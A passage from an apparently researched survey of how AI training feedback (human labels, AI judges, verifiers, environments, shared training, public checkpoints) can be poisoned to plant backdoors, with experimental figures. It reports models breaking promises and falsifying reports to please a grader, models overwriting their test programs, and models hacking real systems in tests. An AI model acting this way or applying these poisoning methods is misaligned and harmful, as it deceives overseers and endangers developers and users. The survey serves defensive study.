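The most successful defence was model merging, which averages the weights of two models that started from the same base. Tong and colleagues merged the grading judge with one trained to compare pairs of answers. The average grade fell from 4.90 to 1.62 and the judge stopped giving top grades, although both judges had been poisoned. They suggest that averaging dilutes the backdoor. Further training on clean data lowered the average grade only to 2.79. Merging did not reduce the small effect of the text-only attack.

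These results show that an attacker can inflate evaluation scores. Tong and colleagues did not train a model on the poisoned judge's scores, and the backdoor would be harder to exploit that way. An ordinary model would almost never write the rare word by chance, so reinforcement learning would have almost no chance to reward it. If one attempt in a GRPO group of eight did contain the word and the other seven received equal scores, its advantage would be 2.65 whether the judge's bonus was three points or a tenth of a point, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. But the model would mainly learn to write the rare word. To teach it a more harmful behaviour, such as praising a certain company, the attacker would need a trigger that occurs together with that behaviour.

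Putting the trigger in the prompt doesn't solve the problem by itself. Tong and colleagues found that a trigger in the instruction raised the grade from 1.46 to 3.81, but in GRPO all the attempts in a group answer the same prompt. If they all receive the same bonus, subtracting the group's mean reward cancels it. The judge would have to rank the answers differently when the trigger is present, as Rando and Tramèr's poisoned reward models did, and even then the backdoor might not reach the finished model.

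### What a preference label can carry

A judge's bias may also have no trigger. Work on subliminal learning suggests that a judge that favours a certain company could do harm even when it rates answers about other subjects. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model's text that is unrelated to the trait. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), the effect is most consistent when both models derive from the same one.

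Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested whether a trait can pass through a judge's choices when the student writes all the text. The student and the judge were separate copies of Qwen 2.5 7B. The student had no added preference and wrote five continuations of each of many number sequences. The judge worked under a system prompt, a standing instruction, that told it to love cats, lions or pandas. The team scored each continuation by how much the instruction changed its probability:

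score = log-probability with the animal instruction − log-probability with a neutral instruction

They then paired the highest-scoring continuation with the lowest and labelled the first as better. Each label carries one bit of information, but the judge's scores also determined which two of the five continuations were paired. Counting that choice gives 20 possible outcomes, or about 4.3 bits per prompt.

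One student trained on these pairs, and a second trained on the same pairs with the labels reversed. With SFT, each student imitated the continuations labelled as better. Both students then answered multiple-choice questions about their favourite animal. The table shows the gap between the two students' preferences, in points, and how far DPO moved the first student from a control trained on a neutral judge's labels.

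| Judge's animal | SFT, between students | DPO, between students | DPO, against control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.22 | 13.34 | 5.47 |
| Lion | 2.26 | 13.24 | 9.51 |
| Panda | 1.35 | 1.36 | 0.29 |

The comparison with the control is a better measure of one biased judge's effect than the gap between students, which also includes the effect of the reversed labels. Compared with the control, DPO had a clear effect for cats and lions and almost none for pandas. Magistrali and colleagues suspect that the judge's original preference for each animal explains the difference. For all three animals, a second round of judging and training increased the gap between students with SFT but reduced it with DPO, so a bias does not necessarily grow from one round to the next.

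The method also depends on access to the judge's log-probabilities, and on subtracting a neutral judge's scores to isolate the bias. Most judges only state which answer is better. When the judge had to choose between two sequences in this way, the effect mostly vanished or reversed. The student trained on normal labels favoured the target animal more than the student trained on reversed labels did on none of the questions about cats, 12% of those about lions and 34% of those about pandas. With a judge that had also acquired the preference through training, these figures rose to 2%, 84% and 62%.

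### Transfer through scores alone

In reinforcement learning, the student keeps writing new answers, and nobody subtracts a neutral judge's scores. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) tested whether a judge's hidden preference can still pass to the student under standard GRPO. The judge was a copy of the student's base model, given a favourite animal through a system prompt or fine-tuning. The students, two small models called Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, wrote lists of invented words or of numbers such as 4.27, and rules kept the animals' names out of the lists. The reward was the log-probability that the judge gave to the list. Each run lasted 80 training steps, with eight attempts per prompt.

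A student's preferences can drift in training for reasons unconnected with the judge. Kim and Choi therefore ran the students in pairs that began with the same weights and prompts, one under a judge that preferred, say, sloths and the other under a judge that preferred lemurs. They defined the student's preference, B, as the average of log P(sloth) − log P(lemur) over 40 test items, and the transfer as:

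S = ½ × (change in B under the sloth judge − change in B under the lemur judge)

Kim and Choi designed 48 conditions by combining two student models, two ways of biasing the judge, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals. They excluded two conditions because the starting model broke the list rules too often, and ran 8 to 28 pairs of students in each of the others. They established transfer in 17 conditions at a 5% false-discovery rate, meaning that no more than 5% of such findings are expected to be false positives. One more condition narrowly missed that threshold. In all 18, the student moved towards its judge's animal, and six of these conditions used lists containing only numbers. The results do not rule out transfer in the remaining 28 conditions.

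The shifts were small. An S of 0.035 means that the ratio of the two animals' likelihoods differs between the paired students by a factor of e^(2S), or about 1.07. If one student assigns the two names equal probability, the other assigns 51.7% to one and 48.3% to the other. Across the 18 cells, the ratio differed by about 2% to 18%.

#### The four stages

Kim and Choi explain the result with an approximation for a single training step:

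change in B ≈ learning rate × sum of (A_i × k_i)

Here A_i is the advantage of attempt i, and k_i measures how much B rises when that attempt becomes more likely. A list of numbers can have a positive k_i even if its content has nothing to do with sloths, because the same weights affect both the list's probability and B. The trait transfers only if the sloth judge gives higher advantages than the lemur judge does to lists with a positive k_i. Kim and Choi divide the process into four stages, and it can fail at any of them.

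The first is emission, in which the judge's favourite animal affects its scores. This happened in 45 of the 46 cells. Judges favoured invented words that shared letters with the animal's name, and in the number lists they slightly favoured larger or smaller numbers, depending on the animal. Most of the number bias remained when the judge was told to hate the animal, so much of the signal came from the animal's name in the instructions rather than from the stated attitude.

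Absorption, which depends on the student, is the correlation between the judges' differences and k_i. It roughly measures whether the lists that the judge favours are ones that move this student towards the animal. Averaged over several versions of each judge, absorption had a correlation of 0.49 with the final transfer across 35 cells. Emission did not predict well which cells would show transfer.

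In the third stage, transfer, these small pushes add up over 80 steps. The student writes different lists as it changes, and the alignment with the judge can appear or reverse. In one group of runs, the alignment was absent at the start and developed during training.

The last stage is behaviour, or whether the shift reaches the student's answers. Kim and Choi sampled answers in 12 cells and found that the student's choice changed in two, but neither change remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. A shift can fail to change the answers because it affects the wrong form of a word. In one sloth–lemur cell, the transfer was twice as large as in a comparable cell, but it did not reach the capitalised singular the student used in its answers.

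#### The control, and judges from other families

To find out whether the judges' preferences caused the shift, Kim and Choi scored every list with both judges of a pair and split the reward into two parts:

reward = average of the two scores + α × half their difference

With α = 1 this is the original reward. With α = 0 both students receive the same reward, so the judge's favourite animal has no effect. In the two cells tested, removing the difference in reward lowered S by 0.107 and 0.084 and eliminated the transfer, while the students changed as much overall as before. That difference accounted for only a few per cent of the variation in reward. Replacing the scores with ranks had no detectable effect on transfer in the same cells, so the judge's ordering of the attempts is enough to transmit the preference.

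The match between judge and student also matters. When Qwen judged the Llama student, or Llama judged the Qwen student, Kim and Choi detected no transfer in any condition. They also found none in 16 tests with larger, 8-billion-parameter judges, half of which came from the student's own family. These judges' scores still reflected their favourite animals, but their preferences among the lists never correlated above 0.12 with those of the student's own judge.

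Using a judge from another family may therefore block most of this effect. If so, Xiaomi's use of an earlier copy of MiMo to grade MiMo's office tasks is riskier than the Olmo team's use of a Qwen judge. Neither developer is known to have used a biased judge, and a grade for the quality of work is a different signal from the probability a judge assigns to a text.

#### Rude, harsh and persuasive judges

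Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with judges instructed to love being rude, harsh or persuasive, each paired with a judge told to love being polite, gentle or neutral. The students still wrote only invented words or numbers. Six of the 12 experimental conditions, each with 40 pairs of students, showed established transfer at the end of training. The students moved towards the judge's trait in four of these conditions and away from it in two. In one of those two, students under the rude judge ended up more inclined to describe themselves as polite than their counterparts did.

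The clearest case was the Qwen student that wrote invented words for a harsh judge. From step 16 onwards, it was more likely to call itself harsh. The probabilities that students gave to the possible answers moved by at most one percentage point. The tests asked students to describe their own manner, so they don't show that a student became ruder or harsher to users.

An attacker would find this channel hard to use because the effect can reverse direction during training, and in one cell it disappeared when the same preference was worded differently in the judge's instructions. The results matter more as a warning that inspecting training text can miss a judge's influence, since the student wrote all of that text itself. Kim and Choi propose measuring emission and absorption before training starts. These measurements correctly identified three of the 12 cells as unlikely to show transfer,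 but a developer would still have to guess which traits to test for.

### Models that track what the grader wants

A judge's influence also depends on how the model responds to being graded. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026) studied four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents about the grader, the automated process that scores the model's answers. One set of documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and another set said the reverse.

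In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for a programming task. The latest version broke the promise 87% of the time after reading documents that said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time after reading that it rewarded honesty. The earliest version broke it 40% and 24% of the time. The latest version's rate before reading any documents was close to 87%, so most of the change came from the belief that the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, which tempted the model to falsify reports, showed a similar pattern.

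Højmark and colleagues found the same trend with choices that have no moral weight, such as single or double quotation marks in code. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law, while their choices between those other authorities changed much less. The increase was clear in two of the four main tests and mixed in the other two. The team checked several other explanations, including that later versions had absorbed the documents better, and found that none accounted for the trend.

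The study did not involve an attacker, but it suggests that control over the grader becomes more valuable as reinforcement learning continues. Normally a corrupted grader has to reward an unwanted behaviour before training can strengthen it. A model that tries to work out what its grader wants might extend a few corrupted rewards to situations where the attacker never rewarded anything. Højmark and colleagues also changed the models' behaviour without changing the grader, so planting false text about a grader could be another method of attack. That would take a lot of text at the scale they used, about 20 million tokens of invented documents for each model in the coding-style tests. Safety training might also weaken a model's tendency to work out what its grader wants before the model is released.

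## Backdoors through automatically checked rewards

A verifier that compares a number with an answer key can't favour a company or an animal the way a judge model can. It gives the same answer the same score every time, and it needs no annotators. In a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, note that many researchers have assumed such rewards are difficult to game. But the program only decides whether an answer passes a check that somebody else supplied. An attacker can still tamper with:

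- the prompts, which can ask for something besides a correct answer that the verifier doesn't check;
- the answer key, where a false entry rewards a false answer;
- the test suite, where deleting the test for a security flaw lets code with that flaw pass;
- the verifier's code, where one added rule could accept any answer containing a certain word;
- the environment, meaning the websites, files, tools and simulated users that an agent works with during training.

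A company that sells ready-made training environments may supply all five. Sabotage could also be mistaken for an accident, because verifiers already contain many unintentional errors. Gupta and Joshi cite errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming problems. They also describe a mathematics checker that accepts answers that are off by one when the correct answer is 10,000 or more.

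### How training amplifies a rare behaviour

Suppose a model trained with GRPO makes eight attempts at a prompt, and two earn 1 while six earn 0:

mean = 2 / 8 = 0.25

standard deviation = √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433

advantage of a success = (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73

advantage of a failure = (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58

The advantage applies to the whole attempt, so training makes everything in a successful attempt more likely, including phrases and habits that did not contribute to the success. Usually this evens out. If a habit appears in four attempts and only one of them succeeds, its advantages (one of +1.73 and three of −0.58) add up to about zero. But if the habit appears in both successes and no failures, its advantages add up to +3.46, and it becomes more common.

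The process speeds up as the behaviour spreads, because more groups contain it. In groups of eight attempts, about 8% of groups contain the behaviour when 1% of attempts show it, and 57% do when 10% of attempts show it.

When all eight attempts score the same, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from a poisoned prompt that it always refuses or always obeys. Some versions of GRPO discard such groups. The attacker needs prompts that the model obeys some of the time, and on which obeying correlates with earning the reward.

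### Two hundred poisoned prompts and an honest verifier

Guo and colleagues built prompts of this kind without changing the verifier. Each prompt combines an ordinary task with a harmful request. Its wording leads a model that refuses the request to leave the task unanswered too. Because the verifier checks only the task, a refusal scores 0 and an attempt that complies and solves the task scores 1, so earning the reward depends on complying with the harmful request.

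The team added 200 of these prompts to training sets of about 8,000 mathematics problems, 13,000 science questions or 10,000 programming problems. They trained five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Each training run made five passes through the data, with eight attempts at each prompt per pass, or about 8,000 attempts at the poisoned prompts. The table gives attack success rates, in per cent, with the trigger present. The control is the same model trained on the same kind of data without the poison.

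| Model | Maths, control | Maths, poisoned | Science, control | Science, poisoned | Code, control | Code, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 13.5 | 74.4 | 13.2 | 71.6 | 13.0 | 74.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.6 | 67.1 | 15.5 | 61.9 | 15.2 | 64.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.2 | 64.3 | 11.0 | 60.5 | 10.8 | 62.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 25.7 | 73.2 | 25.8 | 67.1 | 25.8 | 68.0 |
| Llama3-8B | 10.7 | 75.7 | 11.5 | 72.9 | 11.4 | 76.3 |

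The poison raised the success rate from 15.6% to 67.1% for Qwen2.5-7B trained on mathematics. Guo and colleagues report an average safety loss of 73%, but the average rise in the table is 54 percentage points.

The usual tests would not have revealed the attack. The poisoned models' accuracy on their ordinary tasks was never more than 0.4 points below the control's. When the trigger was absent, their safety scores stayed within 0.6 points of the control's.

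The amount of clean data made little difference as long as the number of poisoned prompts stayed the same. This agrees with Hilel and colleagues' finding that a fixed number of poisoned ratings can be enough, whatever their share of the data. A possible reason is that GRPO calculates advantages separately for each prompt, so clean prompts do not weaken the contrast between complying and refusing within a poisoned group.

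Guo and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) by training Qwen2.5-3B only on poisoned data. With 200 examples each, SFT produced a stronger backdoor on familiar kinds of request, at 78.8% compared with 68.9% for reinforcement learning. On unfamiliar kinds, which involved harmful tasks for agents and harmful code, reinforcement learning reached 81.9% and SFT 38.9%. SFT also did more damage to the model's safety without the trigger, which would make the tampering easier to notice.

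The team tried four defences on the finished models, and the reinforcement learning backdoor's success rate remained between 56.5% and 61.5%. One of the defences, CROW, retrains a model on clean examples to keep its internal activity consistent from layer to layer. It reduced the SFT backdoor's success rate to 23.5% but left the reinforcement learning backdoor's at 61.0%.

In Liu, Li and colleagues' *HarmRLVR* (2025), by contrast, the attacker runs the whole training process openly and rewards harmful answers directly. The attack reached a 96% success rate with 64 prompts, which shows how quickly reinforcement learning can undo safety training. This result does not show how easily an outsider could poison a developer's run.

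### Limits of the prompt attack

Guo and colleagues counted a request as a success if any of eight answers to it was harmful, so their success rates are higher than the share of harmful answers. If every request were equally likely to succeed, a success rate of 67.1% would mean that about 13% of individual answers were harmful, compared with 2% for the control. Some requests are more likely to succeed than others, so the true share is probably higher. In a separate measurement, Qwen2.5-7B's mean score for harmful behaviour rose from 0.05 to 0.35.

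The measured success of the attack also depends on the judge. On one benchmark, two judges gave the poisoned Qwen2.5-7B success rates of 64.5% and 68.8%, while a third, which also rates how specific an answer is, gave it a harmfulness score of 42.6. According to one of the judges, a published jailbreak based on persuasion succeeded against the unpoisoned model more often than the backdoor did against the poisoned one on two of three benchmarks. For models this easy to jailbreak, the backdoor mainly makes harmful answers more convenient to get, rather than newly possible.

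It is unclear how well the attack would work on a frontier model. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters and the lowest poisoned success rate on all three tasks. GRPO would have little to amplify in a model that almost never complies. Longer reasoning does not seem to protect a model. In a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the attack succeeded 84.2% of the time after training on mathematics, and slightly more often when the model reasoned for longer.

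A developer who looked at the training prompts would probably notice the attack, because a harmful request stands out beside a school algebra problem. Someone who read 100 random prompts from the poisoned mathematics set would have about a 91% chance of seeing at least one poisoned prompt. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their trigger needs lengthy instructions and is easier to detect than the short triggers used with SFT. None of the four defences they tested screens the training prompts. A poisoned prompt might be harder to spot in training data for agents, where long prompts are less unusual because a single task may include many files and instructions.

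Unlocking harmful answers is also very different from installing a goal. Guo and colleagues found that the models already gave occasional harmful answers when sampled enough times, and their attack made these answers common when the trigger was present. A model with a secret loyalty would have to look for ways to serve its principal in situations the attacker had never written about. An uncompromised verifier rewards this only if the attacker can make serving the principal's interests part of solving the task. The team says its method currently works only for jailbreak backdoors.

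### False keys, faulty verifiers and weak tests

An attacker who can edit the answer key doesn't need to put a harmful request in the prompt. *MirageBackdoor* (2026) describes a reward that shows what such an attacker might achieve. The model earns the accuracy reward for the true answer on ordinary inputs, and for an answer the attacker chose on inputs with the trigger. The attacker in that study wrote the reward function, which has other components too, but someone who could only change the key might reproduce the accuracy part by adding the trigger to some prompts and replacing their reference answers.

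The model would still have to give the false answer sometimes. If it solved a sum correctly in all eight attempts, a false answer key would give every attempt a reward of 0, and the model would learn nothing. The attack in *MirageBackdoor* begins with supervised fine-tuning, which can make the attacker's answers more likely before reinforcement learning starts.

A verifier that makes errors can still produce a good model. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) found that the pattern of the errors matters more than their number. The study trained models with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With a correct verifier, the share of right answers rose from about 20% to 90%. Random errors mostly slowed this progress. Rejecting correct answers in a certain format also mostly slowed it, because the models learned to avoid that format.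 When the verifier rejected every answer in English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese.

A verifier that accepted every answer containing a particular word did much more damage. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary of the results, accuracy levelled off at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and fell to 0.6% when it was "python", compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier.

Suppose one of the six wrong attempts in the GRPO example contains the favoured word. The verifier now accepts three attempts instead of two, the mean reward rises to 0.375, and the wrong attempt's advantage changes from −0.58 to +1.29. A systematic error rewards the same behaviour each time, so these boosts add up. A random error could give the same boost once, but the next one would probably reward a different behaviour.

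The two words had different effects because they came with different habits. Answers that began with "Certainly" mostly went on to reason correctly. When "python" earned the reward, the model wrote Python-like code and made up its output. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with what they call conditional advantage:

C(t) = average true advantage of the attempts that contain pattern t

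The true advantage is the one a correct verifier would have given. If C(t) is positive, the pattern tends to accompany correct answers, and accuracy usually plateaus below its normal level. If C(t) is negative and the pattern is common from the start, training collapses. Rare patterns with a negative C(t) tend to disappear, because correct rewards suppress them before the verifier's error can reinforce them.

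A verifier's average error rate is therefore a poor guide to how much its errors will harm the trained model. In one test, Egashira and colleagues used a verifier that accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the right one. They then narrowed the error so that the verifier accepted wrong answers only when they were too high, or only when they were too low. The narrower error affected fewer answers at first but led to worse results, apparently because it kept pushing the model in one direction.

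Egashira and colleagues also tried switching between faulty and correct verifiers. Using the correct one at every tenth step largely prevented the plateau, and using it at every second step prevented the collapse. In most cases, though, the model kept producing the rewarded pattern and learned to combine it with correct answers, since a correct verifier does not discourage the pattern when the answer is right.

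The study shows that a consistent error in a verifier can shape a model's behaviour, but it covered one arithmetic task and small models. It had no attacker, and its patterns were not hidden behind a trigger in the prompt. Any developer would notice a collapse from 85.6% to 0.6%, whereas a backdoor would have to leave ordinary performance intact.

Weak tests can also teach unwanted behaviour without marking any answer wrongly. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, models had to work out a general rule from examples, such as a rule for which trains go east. The verifier checked only whether the output labelled the examples correctly, and models learned to list the labels instead of finding a rule. A stricter verifier, which also tested logically equivalent versions of the task, eliminated the shortcut in training experiments. An attacker could instead remove a check, but would not control which shortcut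 the model then found.

Planted examples could point the model to a particular gap in the automatic checker. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which models could overwrite the program that tested their code. Two of eight models learned to do this through reinforcement learning alone, and their real performance stopped improving. Six models first imitated example solutions, 1.2% of which contained this cheating. Two of those six then began to cheat within 100 steps, and their real performance collapsed. The examples made the damage worse, but with so few models it is unclear whether the examples also made cheating more likely.

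### Poisoned environments and shared training

In conventional reinforcement learning, where agents learn to play games or control machines, a training partner can plant a backdoor using only legal moves. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Fox in the Henhouse*, had a victim agent practise against a downloaded opponent. The opponent occasionally made a particular series of moves as a trigger. If the victim responded with the moves the attacker wanted, the opponent started losing on purpose. The scoring was correct throughout, and the victim learned that this response led to winning. With triggers in 3% of the training data, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time at its peak and reduced the victim's total reward by 80%.

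Earlier attacks usually required being able to change the victim's rewards or observations. In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in RL*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) tampered directly with the rewards of two simulated legged robots. The robots' performance fell by 2.2% and 4.6% without the trigger, and by as much as 82.3% and 71.3% with it. The attack through an opponent needs no such access. A language model that practises negotiating with another company's simulated customer could be vulnerable to a similar attack, but neither study used language models.

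In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested poisoned environments on language models at an earlier stage of post-training. Developers often have a strong model carry out tasks on websites or with software tools, then train a smaller model to imitate the recorded steps. In this attack, a web page or tool contains instructions that trick the strong model into sending private information to an outside server. The recording then becomes a training example, so the attacker doesn't need to edit the dataset directly.

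In a simulated shop, 200 poisoned recordings out of 4,000 were enough to make a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model leak data in every test where the trigger appeared. On a set of web tasks, with 2.3% of the recordings poisoned, the attack succeeded 92% of the time against Llama-3.1-8B. The poisoned web recordings had passed through two other models, one that described each recording's goal and one that rated its quality. The trigger was the same text that had tricked the strong model, so some of this success was ordinary prompt injection, in which text a model reads overrides its user's instructions. But the attack text alone worked only 17% of the time in the shop and 41% on the web tasks, which suggests that training on the recordings made the models much more vulnerable.

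Boisvert and colleagues found that rewarding a model for completing tasks did not remove a similar backdoor. They trained the model with GRPO on 200 clean shop tasks. After three rounds, its task success had risen from 35.4% to 45.3%, but the attack success rate had only fallen from 99.7% to 99.6%. The trigger never appeared in these tasks, so the model was never penalised for responding to it. In Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues' *Kerkoporta* (2026), reinforcement learning on automatically checked programming tasks also restored performance without removing the backdoor.

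Shared training gives an attacker more direct influence over reinforcement learning. In decentralised GRPO, several participants write answers to the prompts and exchange them. Each participant then scores all the answers and trains its own copy of the model. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) tested this setup with one malicious participant out of four. The attacker adds extra material to correct answers. The verifier checks only the format and the final result, so these answers earn full reward, and GRPO reinforces the extra material along with the rest.

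This avoids the main difficulty of poisoning reinforcement learning, which is that the attacker has to wait for the model to produce the unwanted behaviour. In one attack, nearly all the honest participants' answers contained a meaningless phrase the attacker had planted within about 40 training steps. In a second, the models learned to calculate that 2 + 2 = 5 in about 90% of relevant cases. In a third, more than half of the programs they wrote loaded a library that an attacker could later make malicious. These behaviours needed no trigger, so they would be easier to find than a backdoor. Most of the experiments used models with only 1.5 billion parameters.

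The attacker did not need the answer key, because it could generate several solutions and use the most common result. When all participants answered the same prompts, the attack failed if the attacker's share of the answers was very small, but when each participant chose its own prompts and wrote every answer to them, a small share was almost as effective as a large one. A developer that generates every answer on its own machines is not exposed to this attack unless someone breaks into them.

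Blagoev and colleagues tested two defences. The first rejects any answer containing a token that the participants' shared model would have been unlikely to write. It stopped the planted phrase and the software library but not the false sum, probably because a small model may write "5" by mistake anyway. The second uses a judge model to look for malicious content. It also stopped the phrase and the library. The models learned the false sum at first but unlearned it after about 50 steps. Neither defence stopped a fourth attack that made answers needlessly long, since an honest participant can also write a long, correct answer.

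## Who can tamper with each source of feedback

The attackers in these experiments had whatever access the researchers gave them. In practice, thousands of people may contribute feedback to one model, but each controls only a small part of that feedback. Far fewer people can change a judge or a verifier, and a single change to either can affect every score in a training run.

| | Human annotators | Product users | AI judges | Verifiers |
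|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change the feedback | Contractors and the vendor's staff | Anyone with an account | The developer's staff, and whoever supplies the judge's weights or rubric | The developer's staff, and suppliers of answer keys, tests and environments |
| What one tampered item controls | One comparison | One rating | An altered rubric or set of weights affects every score the judge gives | A false key affects one prompt; altered code affects every answer it checks |
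| How far one compromise spreads | One person's labels, or every customer of a vendor | One account's ratings | Every model trained with that judge | Every model trained with that verifier or environment |
| Tampering needed in experiments | 0.5% of pairs to mislead a reward model, about 5% to change the finished model | 200 of 2,000 ratings | One rewritten rubric to shift a trained model; 1% of the judge's training data to inflate its grades | 200 prompts added to about 8,000 to 13,000, with the verifier left intact |
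| Trace it leaves | Labels that a vendor may be able to match to a worker | Ratings that the company may be able to match to an account | People can read a changed rubric but not changed weights | People can read changed keys, tests and code |

### Many small contributors or a few powerful ones

One annotator's influence depends on how many people share the work. If 50 annotators divided Rando and Tramèr's 42,537 pairs equally, each would label about 850, or 2%. One of them could mislead the reward model, but three would have to cooperate to reach the 5% that changed the finished model. With 1,000 annotators, it would take 5 people to mislead the reward model and 50 to change the finished model. These figures assume that the annotators also write the prompts.

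Someone who can edit a judge's rubric can corrupt its scores without help. If one judge had graded all of the roughly 25,000 attempts in each step of Xiaomi's training run, an altered rubric would have affected every score. Verifiers limit the damage somewhat, because a false entry in an answer key affects only one prompt. But an attacker who changes the checking program can affect as many scores as one who changes a judge.

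Judges and verifiers are also easier to guard. A developer can require a second person to approve every change to a rubric or a checking program, but can't do the same for every comparison by a thousand contractors. But approval works only if the reviewer recognises the problem, and the reviewers in Ding and colleagues' experiment tended to prefer the altered rubrics. Evidence of tampering is harder to find after training. Banerjee points out that poisoned examples can compromise a model's answers without leaving an obvious trace in the model.

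Human and AI feedback overlap more than the table suggests. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated that 33% to 46% of crowd workers used a language model to complete a summarising task. If annotators do the same when they compare answers, some of the human preferences the developer pays for come from a chatbot. Many annotators might then share one bias, leaving no honest majority to outvote bad labels.

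### Why the poison fractions can't be ranked

The amounts of tampering in the table come from different models, goals and measures, so they don't show which source is easiest to attack. Rando and Tramèr measured how often a reward model ranked two answers correctly. Guo and colleagues counted a harmful request as a success if the model complied in any of eight answers. Hillel and colleagues got their largest effects on multiple-choice questions.

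The fraction of training data an attacker needs to poison can vary widely, even for one model and one goal. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, the attacker wanted Qwen2.5-3B to label any text about AI as negative. When the poison was in a separate training set, 100 poisoned examples (1% of the data) made the attack succeed at least 99% of the time. When the poison was in test questions that the developer reused for training, the success rate stayed below 8% even when 2% of the data was poisoned. The reused questions came from a smaller pool, so they may have covered too few kinds of text about AI for the model to generalise.

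Two attacks on agents differ even more. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Zhang (2026) poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. After clean post-training, the agent ran the attacker's commands about 92% of the time when the trigger was present. Syros and colleagues poisoned the fine-tuning data of another Qwen model of the same size, and at 10% poison their attack never succeeded in unfamiliar code repositories. But their fine-tuning set contained only about 2,400 clean recordings of an agent at work, so 10% meant about 240 poisoned ones, which can be far less text than 0.1% of a pretraining dataset.

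The fractions don't always have the same denominator either. Syros and colleagues express the poison as a share of the clean recordings. They also add a harmless counterpart for every poisoned recording, which teaches the model not to act without the trigger. If ρ is the stated fraction, the poisoned share of the whole training set is:

ρ / (1 + 2ρ)

A stated 50% is therefore 25% of what the model sees, and a stated 10% is about 8%.

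### Data vendors and environment suppliers

Developers buy much of their human feedback from companies that recruit specialists. According to Nolan's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026), Mercor hires experts in fields such as medicine and literature to provide training data for customers that include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Developers also buy training environments. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year.

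An attacker inside a vendor can avoid recruiting many annotators, because permission to edit the vendor's database could give them control over everyone's labels. The attacker might not need to change much. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* describes an attack that needs as few as 90 poisoned examples, few enough to go unnoticed in a contractor's data.

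Mercor confirmed a security breach in spring 2026. A hacking group called TeamPCP had planted code in LiteLLM that collected login credentials. LiteLLM is a free software library that connects applications to AI services, and developers typically download it millions of times a day. Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, later claimed to have taken up to four terabytes from Mercor, including source code and database records. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that Meta suspended its work with Mercor, while OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations.

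These public accounts describe exposed data and don't mention altered labels or examples. An intruder needs only read access to steal data but needs write access to poison it, and the accounts don't establish whether these intruders had both. The breach could still help someone poison data later by showing how customers' projects work and what their data looks like.

A library like LiteLLM carries requests to a model and returns its answers. If a developer used it to query a judge model, malicious code in the library could in principle change the scores on the way back, without touching the judge or its rubric. TeamPCP's code was instead designed to steal credentials, which are easier to sell.

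One supplier's mistake can also affect competing developers. Irregular, a security firm, builds test environments in which developers measure their models' hacking abilities. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta compromised real computer systems during such tests. An Irregular spokesperson attributed all three cases to "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". In Anthropic's case, a misunderstanding had left the machines running Claude connected to the internet, although the models had been told they had no access.

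The fault was accidental and affected evaluation, not training, but it shows that several leading developers relied on one outside firm's environments and that a serious error in them could go unnoticed. If a supplier sold a tampered training environment to the same customers, they could all end up rewarding the same unwanted behaviour.

### Public datasets and checkpoints

Anyone can publish a dataset or a checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights), so an attacker needs no access to the developer but does have to persuade somebody to use the file. *Trained to betray*, a November 2026 Microsoft report by Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, describes how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can make coding agents run an attacker's code.

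Syros and colleagues tested an attack on coding agents in which the attacker publishes a fine-tuned model for others to download. When the agent reads something containing the trigger during a task, such as a file, the model responds with a command that the agent's software runs on the user's computer. The team tested commands that deleted the user's work, leaked everything typed into the command line, or opened the computer to remote control.

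At the 50% setting, the attack succeeded in 84% to 95% of trials in five public code repositories that the models had not trained on. In another test with the same poisoned models, it succeeded 97% and 91% of the time when the user ran them in Claude Code, the program used to record the training examples, but only 37% and 63% of the time in OpenAI's Codex.

An attacker also has to give people a reason to download the poisoned model. After a short round of reinforcement learning, the smaller poisoned model scored 35.6% on TerminalBench-Lite, a set of command-line tasks, compared with 31.0% for the clean original. It still scored slightly lower on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, at 40.9% compared with 42.9%. The larger model stayed below its clean original on both benchmarks. An attacker could advertise the one improved score, but a user who ran several benchmarks might choose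 a different model.

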